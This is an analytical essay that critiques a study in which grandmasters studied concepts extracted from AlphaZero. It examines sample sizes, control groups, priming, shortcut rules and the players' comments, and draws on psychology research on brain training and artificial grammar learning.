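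Detecting a concept-specific gain would be much harder. A control group could spend the same time studying random positions from AlphaZero's games and then take the same tests. If the control group improved from 25% to 37% and the concept group improved from 25% to 47%, the concept-specific gain would be the difference between the two improvements, or 10 percentage points.

This comparison involves four success rates, one for each group in each phase, and each brings its own uncertainty. The difference is also less than half as large as before, and the required number of answers grows with the square of that reduction. The formula becomes

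n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 + 0.25 + 0.19 + 0.23) / 0.10²

where each number in the second bracket is one success rate multiplied by the corresponding failure rate. The result is about 670, so a study should plan for roughly 700 answers from each group in each phase. At twelve puzzles per player in each phase, this means nearly 60 players per group. With only two players in each group, each would need to solve 350 puzzles per phase. At the pace of the original study, ten minutes a puzzle, one phase would take almost 60 hours.

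A smaller study could assign players to the groups at random and compare only their Phase 3 scores. It would need about 380 answers per group, or a little over 30 players in each. These figures assume that the answers are independent, so any correlation between one player's answers would increase the numbers needed.

A study with 60 participants would have to include weaker players, because there are not that many current and former world champions to recruit. Schut warns that weaker players might need a different kind of teaching.

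## Could the players have improved without learning the concepts?

Even if the gain is real and would appear again in a repeat of the study, the players might not have learned the concepts. Between Phase 1 and Phase 3, they also saw what kinds of move AlphaZero tends to choose, got used to an unusual test and found out how badly they had done on it. Any of these could have produced a general gain.

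### Looking for stranger moves

Schut and colleagues argue that priming players to look for counterintuitive moves should affect top players less than weaker ones, since top players already look for them.

Grandmasters do have this habit, but the players may not have used it fully on every puzzle. They had about ten minutes for each one, and how much of that to spend on strange moves depended on how often they expected such a move to be best. In these puzzles, strange moves were best unusually often. Schut and colleagues explain in the preprint that a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero had preferred a different move in every puzzle. That version was already very strong, so a move it missed is unlikely to be obvious.

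A player who has just studied twelve such solutions would have good reason to spend more time on odd-looking moves. This priming may also help a world champion more than a club player, who could find plenty of odd moves but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

The published Phase 1 answers give mixed evidence about priming. In several of them, the grandmaster chose a natural move and missed AlphaZero's stranger one, which suggests that priming could have helped. But one grandmaster, playing White and already a pawn down, needed no hint to consider an unconventional move and correctly pushed a pawn to g4, even though this removed some of the cover around White's king.

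I doubt that priming players to distrust natural moves explains much of the gain by itself. A player who knows that the obvious move is probably wrong still has to find the right one among many other legal moves. Priming would explain more if the players had also learned what sort of unusual move to look for.

### Learning AlphaZero's style

The researchers asked the players for the move they would play, or a ranked list of candidates, and then marked the answers against AlphaZero's choice. But the best move to play against a person can differ from the move AlphaZero chooses. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero, playing Black, pushed a pawn to g4 and forced the draw immediately. A grandmaster objected that other moves also kept the draw while giving White a chance to go wrong, and that "practically no one would play it". This is good advice for a game between people, but AlphaZero learned by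 playing an equally strong opponent, and nothing in its search favors drawing moves that set the opponent harder problems.

After Phase 2, a player could reasonably conclude that the aim was to predict AlphaZero's move. Simply understanding this could raise the player's score.

The players also had a good chance to learn AlphaZero's style from the study materials, which showed the search's top three choices for each of the first few moves of a solution. Schut and colleagues describe several differences between AlphaZero's play and human play that appear across many concepts. AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do, and more to space and active pieces. It readily switches play from one side of the board to the other. It also doesn't prioritise quick wins, because its training gave no extra reward for them.

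For example, one grandmaster chose to sacrifice a bishop on h7 to attack the king, which leads only to a draw. AlphaZero moved a pawn one square, to f3, and kept its advantage. From a few such examples, a player might learn to choose a quiet move over an attack when unsure between them.

Phase 2 was also better suited to learning a style than to learning concepts. The players had an hour for twelve positions, or about five minutes each. That is not long to work out three unlabelled concepts, but it may be enough to notice what the solutions have in common.

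A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Imagine a grandmaster who lists AlphaZero's move among the candidates in 70% of puzzles, both before and after studying. The player's score is

score = L × C

where L is the proportion of puzzles in which AlphaZero's move is on the list, and C is how often the player chooses it when it is there.

- Before studying, the player chooses it 36% of the time, so the score is 0.70 × 0.36, or about 25%.
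- After studying, the player chooses it 67% of the time, so the score is 0.70 × 0.67, or about 47%.

These scores match the grandmasters' combined results in the two phases, yet the imaginary player has not thought of any new moves. The player has learned something general that might be useful in real games, but it is not one of the thirteen concepts.

Two published puzzles give some evidence against this explanation. In one, the grandmaster considered three moves, none of them AlphaZero's. In the other, the one with the bishop sacrifice, the player considered at least four moves and did not mention AlphaZero's pawn move. If such cases were typical, L was well below 70% in Phase 1, and better choices alone could not have raised the score to 47%. But Schut and colleagues picked these puzzles to illustrate differences between people and AlphaZero, so they may not be typical.

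The researchers also noticed that in Phase 3 the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. They suggest that the players may have learned the concept but fallen back on familiar strategies. These mentions would be better evidence of learning if they had been less frequent in Phase 1, but the researchers do not give that comparison, which they could make from the players' notes. A rise in L would show that the players were thinking of moves they had previously missed, while a rise in C alone would suggest that they had mainly got better at guessing which candidate AlphaZero preferred.

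### When several moves are good

Predicting AlphaZero's preferences would be especially helpful in positions with several good moves. Schut and colleagues kept such puzzles, explaining that AlphaZero's estimates of how good each move is are noisy, and that requiring one clearly best move would leave mostly tactical puzzles and exclude interesting strategic ones. These reasons are sensible, but keeping the puzzles makes agreement with AlphaZero a less reliable measure of good play.

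In one drawn position, AlphaZero moved a rook to d1, while the grandmaster preferred to move the rook or the king to e1. Schut and colleagues call this puzzle a shortcoming of their method because there were "many other viable options". They had required AlphaZero's preferred line to differ from an inferior line in estimated value, number of search visits, or both, but that doesn't show that every alternative is worse.

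Suppose that half the puzzles have two equally good moves, and that a player always finds both but never solves the other puzzles. Choosing between the two at random gives a score of 25%. If the player learns AlphaZero's style and picks its move nine times in ten, the score rises to 45%, even though the player's moves are no better than before.

The real proportion of such puzzles could be much smaller. Anyone with a strong chess program could estimate it, since the researchers have published the positions. With the players' answers, they could also measure how much each chosen move worsened the player's position. If the players found better moves in Phase 3, their moves should have worsened their positions less on average. If they only learned to choose among equally good moves as AlphaZero does, they would agree with it more often, but that average would stay about the same.

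### Practice, effort and marking

Twelve more puzzles would hardly make world champions better at puzzles in general, but they could have helped the players get used to this unusual kind. Many chess puzzles have a winning move to find. Here, the researchers told the players that a position might be good, equal or bad for them, and that the answer might be a calculation or a general plan. Some of AlphaZero's solutions led only to a slight advantage or a draw, and seeing this during practice could have helped players stop searching for a win that wasn't there.

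The players may also have tried harder in Phase 3. The first grandmaster had missed all twelve puzzles and would have discovered this on seeing the solutions, which would give most champions a reason to concentrate. Since the players worked at home, they may have spent longer than the two hours requested. Extra time wouldn't necessarily help, though. Schut and colleagues suspect that overthinking led the players to miss some correct answers.

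The gain could also have come from the marking, because the researchers also judged the reasoning in the players' notes. After reading AlphaZero's lines, a player might describe a plan in Phase 3 more as the marker expected, and so get credit for a move that would have been marked wrong in Phase 1. A marker who knew which phase an answer came from might also unintentionally be more generous in Phase 3. Schut and colleagues do not report hiding the phase from the marker.

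The marking is worth checking because even one borderline decision could affect whether the gain is statistically significant. The researchers could do this without publishing anyone's answers by shuffling them, removing the phase labels and giving them to a strong player who doesn't know which puzzles belonged to which phase. They could also report how many moves were correct regardless of the reasoning.

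### How psychologists learned to use better control groups

Psychologists have faced similar problems when studying brain training, which means doing mental exercises to try to improve memory, attention or intelligence. Simons, Boot and colleagues (2016), in *Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?*, reviewed the studies that leading companies and their supporters cited as evidence that the exercises work. They found plenty of evidence that people improve at the exercises they practise, less evidence that they improve at closely related tasks, and little evidence that they improve at distantly related tasks or in everyday life. None of the studies followed all the practices that the reviewers considered essential.

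They give the example of people who take a driving test, spend ten hours on attention exercises and then drive better on a second test. The exercises may have done nothing. The drivers might have improved because they had taken the test before, because they expected to improve, or because they wanted to show that the ten hours had been worthwhile. A comparison group that takes both tests but does no training would account for familiarity with the test, but not for the drivers' expectations or their wish to justify the training.

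An active control group does a different activity during the training period. A good control activity is as demanding and engaging as the training, and lacks only the element researchers want to test.

Even then, the two groups may expect different results. Boot, Simons and colleagues argue in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (2013) that an active control is adequate only if both groups expect to improve equally. They ran two surveys of 200 people each, according to a University of Illinois news release, *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies*. Participants watched a short video of either an action game or a slower game that researchers had used as a control, such as Tetris. They then learned about several tests of perception and attention and predicted whether playing the game would improve their scores.

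People expected the action game to help more on exactly those tests where earlier studies had found that it did. Those studies therefore couldn't rule out expectations as the cause of their results, though this doesn't prove that expectations were the cause. Goncalves et al. (2026) note that critics still fault video-game training studies for failing to control expectations, and that some trials have now found that expectations affect results.

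Research on chess lessons shows that a gain can mislead without the right comparison group. *Your move* (2017) describes an earlier meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet. It covered 24 studies, with 2,788 young people who received chess lessons and 2,433 who did not. The chess groups did better on cognitive and academic tests by 0.34 standard deviations, a modest but useful amount. But almost none of the studies had an active control, a comparison group that does a different activity instead of chess.

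Sala and Gobet then ran two experiments in Italian primary schools, reported in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017). In the first, 53 children had 25 hours of chess lessons, 82 had the same amount of draughts and 98 had only their normal schooling. After adjusting for the children's ages and earlier scores, Sala and Gobet found no significant difference in mathematics between the groups. They had not assigned the classes at random.

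In the second experiment, they randomly assigned three classes, with 52 children in total, to chess, the board game Go or normal lessons. The same instructor taught both games, which replaced 15 hours of mathematics and science. The average scores on a six-question mathematics test were:

| Class | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2.13 | 2.50 |
| Go | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Normal lessons | 1.53 | 2.40 |

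The first row shows that the chess class improved, but the class that had normal lessons improved more. With one class in each condition, we can't learn much about how effective each activity was, but the results show why a rise from one test to the next is weak evidence about its cause.

In *Cognitive Training* (2022), a newer review, Gobet and Sala combined meta-analyses of several kinds of training, including chess, music and video games. For tasks only loosely related to the training, the average benefit was 0.12 standard deviations when they included all types of control group. It fell to zero when they included only active controls and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. For chess, the estimate fell from 0.13 to 0.01, although the second figure comes from only three samples. Because they made both changes together, we can't attribute the whole difference to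 better controls. A rival analysis by Au and colleagues found little difference between active and passive controls, but Gobet and Sala argue that it counted some studies more than once and mixed closely related tasks with loosely related ones.

This doesn't mean the grandmasters' gain would also disappear with a better control. They studied and were tested on chess positions, a much closer match than chess and school mathematics. Gobet and Sala find that improvements on closely related tasks are real, with little or no placebo effect. This makes sense for chess puzzles, since expecting to do well might make a player persist longer but can't supply a difficult move. A control group matters here mainly because it could show which part of the studying helped.

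Simons and colleagues also accept weaker designs in early-stage research, and Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. But early successes often fail stricter tests. Simons and colleagues report that only 25% to 30% of drugs that reach the final stage of testing in the United States do well enough to go on sale.

### The missing comparison

Different control groups would rule out different explanations for the grandmasters' gain.

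| What the control group does in Phase 2 | What it would account for |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Familiarity with the test |
| Analyses the Phase 1 puzzles again without solutions | Also the extra time and effort |
| Studies AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles | Also priming and learning AlphaZero's style |

The second option resembles a suggestion in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills* (Sala, Foley and Gobet, 2017) to compare children who receive chess lessons with children who only play chess. The third would be the most useful, and resembles the comparison Schut and colleagues made with their network student.

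For people, the control puzzles would need to be as difficult and surprising as the concept puzzles. Ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games might be duller, and players who studied them would get less practice at finding strange moves. The researchers should also check that both groups put in similar effort. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* (2025), a trial of brain training in older adults, compared motivation, enjoyment and training time between its two groups and found no significant differences. The people who did the training got better at the exercises, but the benefits beyond those exercises were limited.

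The neatest solution is to use each group as the other's control. Half the players would study concept A and half concept B, and everyone would take tests on both. Both groups would study equally interesting AlphaZero puzzles and have the same reasons to expect improvement. If the test puzzles for A were easier, both groups would benefit equally.

Here are the average gains that different explanations would predict, using made-up numbers in percentage points:

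| Explanation | Studied concept | Other concept |
|---|---|---|
| General gain only | 22 | 22 |
| Concept-specific gain only | 22 | 0 |
| Some of each | 22 | 12 |

Simons and colleagues describe psychological research on whether training one skill improves another. People who are good at inductive reasoning (finding the rule behind a pattern) tend to be fairly good at spatial reasoning, but training in either did not improve the other.

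A crossed study would also need fewer players than one with a separate control group. Detecting a 10-point difference in final scores would still take about 380 answers of each kind, but every player would give both kinds. If each player gave twelve of each, 32 players would be enough, instead of more than 60. A tired or unusually determined player would distort the comparison less, because their tiredness or determination would affect their answers to both sets of puzzles.

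The researchers could have run a simple version of this in the original study by giving each player some of another player's Phase 3 puzzles, since the players had studied different concepts. Four players would still have been too few for a firm answer, but equally large gains on their own puzzles and the other player's would have been a reason to doubt that the gains came from learning the concepts.

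Learning one concept can help with another, so researchers running a crossed study might count part of what players learned as a general gain. They could reduce this problem by choosing two concepts with no known connection, using Schut and colleagues' map of which AlphaZero concepts tend to occur together. Schut and colleagues found that a network trained on one concept improved more on related concepts than on unrelated ones.

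If players then improved more on the concept they had studied, priming, practice and AlphaZero's general style could not easily explain the difference. But the players could still have improved by learning a simple rule that happened to work on that concept's puzzles.

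## Could a narrow rule of thumb solve the test puzzles?

The grandmasters had never seen the Phase 3 puzzles, so they can't have remembered the answers. But a narrow rule of thumb could still have worked if the test puzzles shared some simple feature with the ones they had studied.

New puzzles expose a shortcut only if they differ from the studied ones in a way that makes it fail. Schut and colleagues did not arrange for this. They used the same concept vector, v, to select all eight puzzles for a concept. Each puzzle had to satisfy

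v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ stands for the network's activations along AlphaZero's preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ for its activations along an inferior one. Because the split between the phases was random, the test puzzles resembled the studied ones about as closely as the studied ones resembled each other.

### Where the puzzles came from

In the preprint, Schut and colleagues say they looked for prototypes among 30,000 positions sampled from AlphaZero's games. To find the concept vectors, they had simulated 1,308 games from a catalogue of standard openings and kept 3,974 positions, about three per game. They don't say whether the 30,000 positions came from the same games.

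They then applied four filters before showing any prototypes to the grandmasters:

- AlphaZero's evaluation of the position had to match the results when it played the position out against itself.
- A slightly weaker version of AlphaZero had to prefer a different move.
- The solution could not be one that chess theory already supplies, for example in a database of solved endgames.
- The predicted result had to stay the same throughout the solution.

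None of these filters stops two of a concept's puzzles from coming from the same game or the same opening.

Puzzles from the same game are probably rare. If the researchers had drawn eight puzzles at random from 3,974 positions spread evenly over 1,308 games, at least two would have come from the same game about 1.4% of the time. Across thirteen concepts, the chance of this happening at least once is about one in six. The real chance may be higher, because two positions a few moves apart in one game are likely to fit the same vector.

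A more realistic worry is that the puzzles share an opening, which largely determines the pawn structure and so suggests plans. To check their method on familiar material, Schut and colleagues fitted vectors to AlphaZero's preferred lines in twelve well-known openings, including the French Defence and the Ruy Lopez. The inequalities held for about 99% of the test data, so one vector can capture plans typical of an opening. But the researchers don't report how well these vectors fit positions from other openings, so the vectors may be less specific to their openings than this figure suggests.

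The teachability filter could also have favoured concepts with shortcuts, because a simple feature common to all of a concept's prototypes would make them easier for the student network to learn. Machine-learning researchers call it shortcut learning when a network picks up a pattern that works on its training examples, and on test examples from the same source, but fails elsewhere. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network to predict the paths of orbiting planets, which it did well. When they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation.

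AlphaZero's student probably learned more than shortcuts, because training on one concept helped it on random positions more than training on random positions did. A trick that worked only on that concept's puzzles would not have this effect.

### How alike do the puzzles look?

The best reply to the worry about shortcuts is that the published examples don't look much alike. Schut and colleagues show puzzles from both phases for three concepts. This table simplifies their descriptions.

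| Concept | Studied in Phase 2 | Tested in Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving one's pieces while restricting the opponent's | White bishop, move 9; White queen, move 21 | White bishop, move 24 (solved); Black bishop, move 22 (solved) |
| Controlling the centre by unusual manoeuvres | Black bishop, move 5 | White knight, move 10 (solved) |
| Using extra space despite having less material | White pawn, move 33 | White pawn, move 18 (missed) |

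The puzzles come from different stages of the game, and often a different piece makes the key move. A rule such as "move the bishop" would fit some of them, but a position usually has several possible bishop moves, and the rule isn't enough to pick the right one. In the third row, both solutions are pawn moves, yet the player solved the first puzzle before studying and missed the second afterwards. A player following a crude surface rule would probably not produce these results.

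However, the table covers only eight of about a hundred puzzles, and the authors chose them as illustrations. A shortcut could also depend on something less visible than which piece moves. For instance, all four solutions in the first row are quiet moves that interfere with the opponent's plans, and a player could have learned to expect such moves.

Anyone can examine the rest of the puzzles, which the authors have published as Dataset S01. A simple analysis would record several features of each position:

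- the pawn structure, and the opening it most likely came from
- the piece that moves, and the part of the board it moves to
- whether the move is a capture, a check or neither

The next step would be to compare each test puzzle with the studied puzzles for its own concept and with those for other concepts. If puzzles for the same concept are no more alike than puzzles for different concepts, a surface rule becomes much less plausible. Schut and colleagues do not report such a comparison in the preprint or the main text of the article.

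A more direct check would be to write a simple program that, for each test puzzle, finds the most similar studied puzzle and plays the corresponding move. If its moves often matched AlphaZero's, a high test score would be poor evidence that a player had learned the concept.

### Learning a grammar, or only pairs of letters?

Psychologists faced a similar problem in research on artificial grammars. In 1967, Arthur Reber reported experiments in which people memorised strings of letters that followed hidden rules. They then judged whether new strings followed the rules, and did better than chance, although they couldn't say what the rules were. Reber concluded that they had learned the grammar unconsciously.

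One widely used grammar uses the letters M, R, T, V and X. Every string starts with M or V, and a diagram shows which letters can come next at each point. VXVT and MTTVRX are grammatical, but VXX is not because this grammar never allows two Xs in a row.

Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, suspected that people were learning which pairs of letters occur rather than the grammar. In their first experiment, 59 students spent ten minutes studying 20 grammatical strings. Another 30 studied only a list of the letter pairs in those strings, which was not enough to work out the whole grammar. Both groups then judged the same new strings.

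Students who had seen whole strings did better on the full test, mainly because they knew which letters could start a string. Perruchet and Pacteau then set aside the 16 of the 100 test items that broke the rules only in their first letter. On the other 84, students who had seen whole strings were right 59.3% of the time, and those who had seen only pairs, 61.0%. So the usual result did not show that anyone had learned the grammar.

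The second experiment was effectively a near-miss test, using strings that look right but break the rules. Everyone studied strings this time. Some ungrammatical test strings contained a forbidden pair, like VXX. Others contained only permitted pairs but had one in the wrong place. For example, MV and VX are both allowed, but MVX is not.

Perruchet and Pacteau scored the students by taking the percentage of ungrammatical strings they rejected and subtracting the percentage of grammatical strings they rejected. Guessing gives zero on average. The students scored 19.6 on strings with forbidden pairs but only 7.0 on strings with misplaced pairs. The second score was still higher than the score of students who had studied random strings, so the first group had learned a little about where pairs belong, mostly at the start of a string.

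In a third experiment, students studied the strings and then rated how confident they were that they had seen each possible pair. The researchers used these ratings to simulate a person who rejects any string containing an unfamiliar pair. On the first experiment's test, again without the 16 easy items, the simulation scored 18.9 and real students scored 17.2. *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning* (Dienes, Broadbent and Berry, 1991) similarly reports that people's judgments of isolated parts of strings were enough to explain how well they classified whole strings.

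Lee Brooks and John Vokey offered another explanation, that people compare each new string with whole strings they remember. In their experiments, people were more likely to accept a string that differed by one letter from one they had studied. But Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, describe a later study by Knowlton and Squire that also controlled how often pairs and triples of letters appeared. Similarity to whole strings then had no effect, which favours the explanation based on fragments.

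Reber and another researcher, Robert Mathews, replied to Perruchet and Pacteau, who wrote in *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar* (1991) that neither reply disputed their main findings. Mathews argued that people learn richer rules when they study a more complex grammar for longer. Reber objected that showing all the strings at once in a booklet encourages people to look for rules consciously. Perruchet and Pacteau answered that Reber had sometimes presented strings the same way, and that the one direct comparison they knew of had found no significant difference.

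Later evidence suggests that what people learn depends on how they study. In *Similarity Effects in Artificial Grammar Learning*, the judgments of people who did a matching task depended on whether a string contained familiar fragments, and not on whether it was grammatical. After an editing task, judgments depended on grammaticality and not on familiar fragments. This is mildly encouraging for the grandmasters, whose task was more like editing than matching because they had to commit to an answer and then compare it with AlphaZero's.

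### What happens when the letters change?

Reber had a stronger argument for abstract learning. In 1969, he reported that people still benefited from what they had learned when the new strings used different letters but the same grammar. Knowing that VX is a permitted pair does not directly help if the test contains no V or X.

This effect is usually small. Redington and Chater report that people typically classify 55% to 60% of such strings correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. People with no training have sometimes scored 56% to 60%, perhaps because they learn during the test what a typical string looks like. Many early studies had no untrained group, so they couldn't rule this out.

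Better-controlled studies suggest that the effect is real. In one, people who trained on letters and were tested on musical tones got 56% right, while an untrained group got 49%. In another, the scores were 59% and 51%. Gomez and Schvaneveldt found that people could transfer their knowledge to new letters after studying whole strings but not after studying isolated pairs. This is good evidence that people can learn something from whole strings that they don't learn from pairs alone.

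People may still have learned much less than the grammar. In the standard materials, the first two letters of a grammatical string always differ from each other. A person who rejected every string that broke this rule and accepted all the others would get 58% right, whatever letters were used.

People may also do the abstract thinking only during the test. Perruchet and Pacteau imagine someone who has studied CVCPVV and SCPTVV and then has to judge DJDMJJ. The person might remember the old strings, notice that they also end in a repeated letter, and accept the new one. Redington and Chater showed that a model that stores only pairs and triples during training, and compares their patterns at test, can do considerably better than people. But a newer study, *Two types of motifs enhance human recall and generalization of long sequences*, finds that learning which items follow which cannot by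 itself explain how people transfer patterns to new sequences.

A weak rule can score 58% in these experiments, where there are only two possible answers, but a chess player has to choose one move from dozens. A rule would have to be much more informative to produce the grandmasters' gain on its own. It could be less informative if the player had already narrowed the choice to three or four good moves, as grandmasters usually can.

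### How far does chess knowledge travel?

Even real chess knowledge can be narrow. In *Specialization Effect and Its Influence on Memory and Problem Solving in Expert Chess Players* (2009), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested experts on positions from openings they did and did not specialise in. Within their specialism, the experts performed about as well as players one standard deviation stronger in general skill.

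A grandmaster could therefore learn one of AlphaZero's ideas in a particular pawn structure and fail to recognise it in another. Such knowledge would still be useful, and much of a grandmaster's skill may consist of it. But it would not count as functional acquisition if the concept applies more widely.

Psychologists call applying what you learned to a similar situation near transfer, and applying it to a very different one far transfer. Barnett and Ceci (2002) argue in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* that the new situation can differ in subject matter, place, time, purpose, social setting and form, such as a written test instead of a practical one. In Phase 3, the grandmasters worked on the same kind of written puzzle as before, again at home and for the same researchers, so the transfer was near on almost all of these dimensions.

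### Tests that could expose a shortcut

The most useful addition would be near-miss positions, in which the concept's usual move is tempting but wrong. In the bishop puzzle, for example, researchers could look for a small change that still allows the bishop's move to g5 but makes the weakened pawn harmless, then use a strong chess program to confirm that another move had become better. Outside researchers could do this without AlphaZero because an open-source version, Lc0, still competes at the highest level, according to Schut and colleagues.

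Players would see the original and altered positions mixed together, both before and after studying, and never both versions of the same position. These invented figures show how the results could separate a narrow heuristic from functional acquisition:

| | Plays the move when it is right | Plays the move when it is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before studying | 25% | 10% | 15 points |
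| After learning a narrow heuristic | 47% | 32% | 15 points |
| After functional acquisition | 47% | 10% | 37 points |

The second column can distinguish the last two rows, but the first, which matches the grandmasters' combined scores, can't. Detecting a rise from 10% to 32% would take about 50 near-miss answers in each phase, by the formula used earlier for comparing two phases. Four players could provide these by each attempting twelve or thirteen extra puzzles per phase, which would take each of them a little over two hours at the original pace.

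Grandmasters might pass this test even if they had learned only a crude rule. They could use the rule to find a candidate move, then calculate whether it works and reject it if it doesn't. This would be a good way to apply a concept, as long as the rule led them to consider the move wherever the concept called for it.

Researchers would therefore also need positions where the concept applies but that look unfamiliar. They could choose test puzzles that differ from every studied puzzle in opening, pawn structure and the piece to be moved, much as Reber changed the letters. Swapping the colours or reflecting the board would not be enough, because a grandmaster would easily recognise the original position. AlphaZero's developers could use the concept vector to check that the concept still applies to the new positions.

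A test several weeks later would show whether the gain lasts. It would be less useful for detecting a rule of thumb, because a short rule can be easier to remember than a complicated idea. But a player who had relied on fresh memories of particular positions would probably do worse.

Full games would test whether players can recognise a concept without being told there is something to find. Suitable positions might not come up often, so researchers could have the grandmasters play a strong program from prepared positions. The players would have to carry out the whole plan, and their results would not depend on whether each move matched AlphaZero's. If they had learned to use the concept, their results should improve more in these positions than in equally difficult ones that call for a different concept.

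## Do the players' comments show that they understood the ideas?

No one has run these tests, so the players' written comments are the most direct evidence of what they were thinking. Schut and colleagues say the comments indicate that the players understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. How much we can learn from a comment depends largely on when the player wrote it. A grandmaster can usually explain a good move after seeing it, but that doesn't mean they would have found it, or that they could find a similar one.

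### One concept from start to finish

The bishop puzzle belongs to the concept with the most detailed published record. Schut and colleagues describe it as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. They discuss four of the concept's puzzles, two from each phase, and the same grandmaster tried all four.

In the first, the player missed White's ninth move, bishop to g5 (9.Bg5), which provokes Black into moving a pawn to h6 and makes a later queen sacrifice work. After reading AlphaZero's lines, the player called the move "clever" and gave two reasons. If White doesn't provoke the pawn, Black can get a good position by moving a knight to h5 and then pushing another pawn to f5, but that push is weaker with a pawn on h6. The pawn on h6 is also a "hook", a target that White can attack with a pawn to open lines towards the king.

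The player could have taken the first reason straight from AlphaZero's lines. The second goes beyond the lines printed with the puzzle, so the player was doing more than repeating them. But any strong attacking player already knows about hooks. In the quoted comment, the player doesn't mention the queen sacrifice, which the researchers identify as the potentially novel part. The sacrifice isn't in the printed lines either, so the player may never have seen it.

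In the second puzzle, the player wanted to push a pawn to g5 and line up both rooks on the edge of the board. AlphaZero's move, queen to d2 (21.Qd2), stops a Black knight from reaching e4 and prepares to push a pawn away from White's king to b4. Players normally avoid exposing their king like this, but in one of AlphaZero's lines White gives up the pawn and moves the rooks across the board to attack the Black king.

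Again after reading the solution, the player wrote that the queen move was "useful" because it stopped the knight, protected a pawn and helped with a later push to b4. The player described that push as "not natural". In the PNAS article, Schut and colleagues write that the grandmaster found the idea "useful" but "not natural", and cite this as support for their view that the combination of ideas was novel. But the player was describing two different moves, so the comment is good evidence that the pawn push was surprising and weaker evidence that the whole plan was new.

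In Phase 3, the player found AlphaZero's move in two of the four puzzles, after finding none in Phase 1. One was bishop to b3 (24.Bb3), which ties a Black rook to the defence of a pawn before White starts playing on the other side of the board. The other was a Black move, bishop to c6 (22...Bc6), which discourages White from pushing a pawn to f4 because it would weaken White's pawns. Both moves interfere with the opponent's plans first, as the queen move did.

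These explanations come from the researchers, however. Neither the preprint nor the main text of the article quotes the player's reasons for either move.

| Phase | AlphaZero's move | Player's move | Quoted comment from the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bishop to g5 | Bishop to e3 | Written after seeing the solution |
| 1 | Queen to d2 | Pawn to g5 | Written after seeing the solution |
| 3 | Bishop to b3 | Bishop to b3 | None |
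| 3 | Bishop to c6 | Bishop to c6 | None |

The player's own reasons would matter most in the last two rows. We can infer a little about them from the scoring rule, since the researchers would have marked either answer wrong if the player had given incorrect reasoning. But a player who gave the right move and few reasons could still have passed.

A player can find the right move without seeing the whole plan. In a puzzle from another concept, the player correctly moved a knight to f4 in Phase 3 but missed AlphaZero's follow-up two moves later, retreating the other knight to g1. The player later called the retreat "quite nice actually".

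### A good explanation, then a wrong move

The researchers also describe a concept that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn, using extra space to make up for less material. In Phase 1, the player was a pawn down and correctly pushed a pawn to g4 (33.g4). After reading AlphaZero's lines, the player admitted missing a later queen move but explained the plan well, saying that White has compensation for the lost pawn and is in no hurry because Black has "zero counterplay".

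This is as clear an account of an AlphaZero plan as any comment in the study. Yet in Phase 3, the same player missed AlphaZero's move, pawn to a4 (18.a4), in another puzzle from that concept. The player considered the move but rejected it because Black could reply with rook to c5 to try to keep the extra material. In AlphaZero's line, the rook is badly placed on c5, and White keeps pushing the pawn to weaken Black's position.

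So the player could explain the idea in one position and still fail to trust it in another. The player had also found the first move before studying anything. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but the case is a good reason not to treat an intelligent comment in Phase 2 as a sign that the player will solve similar puzzles in Phase 3.

As often happened in Phase 3, the player mentioned AlphaZero's move, pawn to a4, but chose another. If Schut and colleagues are right that familiar strategies interfered, the player noticed the move because of studying AlphaZero's solutions but rejected it out of a long habit of counting material.

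The player may equally have been able to think of the move all along. Grandmasters consider several moves in most positions, and pushing a pawn to a4 is not unusual. The reasons in the notes could help distinguish these explanations. A player who wrote "this gains space, and the missing pawn may not matter" would at least be applying the idea from Phase 2, while one who gave no reason might just be listing moves.

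One published comment supports the view that players sometimes already had the right idea. In the puzzle where a grandmaster sacrificed a bishop on h7, AlphaZero preferred a quiet pawn move. Before seeing that move, the grandmaster wrote that White would be "clearly better" after protecting a pawn, but admitted to "getting addicted to more forced attacking lines". After seeing it, the grandmaster called the sacrifice "too emotional". The grandmaster hadn't considered AlphaZero's exact move, but already knew that quiet play was promising. Studying more solutions like this one might improve the grandmaster's choices without adding a new idea.

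### Did the players lack ideas or calculation?

The blogger jk_182 makes a related objection in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* (2024), a post on the chess website Lichess. The blogger argues that people often know a concept and spot it in a position, but don't play the move because they miss something important several moves later. Weighing up ideas can also be harder than finding them. The grandmasters may therefore have known AlphaZero's concepts but missed its moves because they calculate less well than it does.

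The blogger's example is the bishop puzzle, where the queen sacrifice leaves White better if Black's pawn is on h6 but much worse if it is still on h7. A player could understand how to provoke pawn weaknesses and still not see that this weakness makes the queen sacrifice work four moves later.

Another of the players' comments fits this objection. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved its queen to a1, keeping the queens on the board. The grandmaster chose a different move and later explained that they would have worried about Black attacking by pushing a pawn to f4. AlphaZero's answer to that attack depended on a knight move and then a bishop move, which the player called "quite hard to spot". The player understood the danger but didn't see the tactic that dealt with it. Schut and colleagues cite this puzzle as a case where AlphaZero can take risks because it calculates more, and they accept that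 people can't acquire its computing power.

However, the players' weaker calculation explains their missed puzzles better than it explains their improvement. An hour of studying solutions won't make a world champion much better at calculating. It could help them decide which lines to calculate, but that skill is a large part of chess knowledge. If the players got better at choosing lines only in positions that suited the studied concept, it would be reasonable to say they had learned something about it.

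Calculation and understanding are also hard to separate, because a player has to judge the position at the end of each line. The player who rejected the pawn move to a4 saw Black's reply. They may have made a calculation error by stopping too soon, or they may have overvalued Black's extra material, which would be a failure to apply the idea that the concept is supposed to contain.

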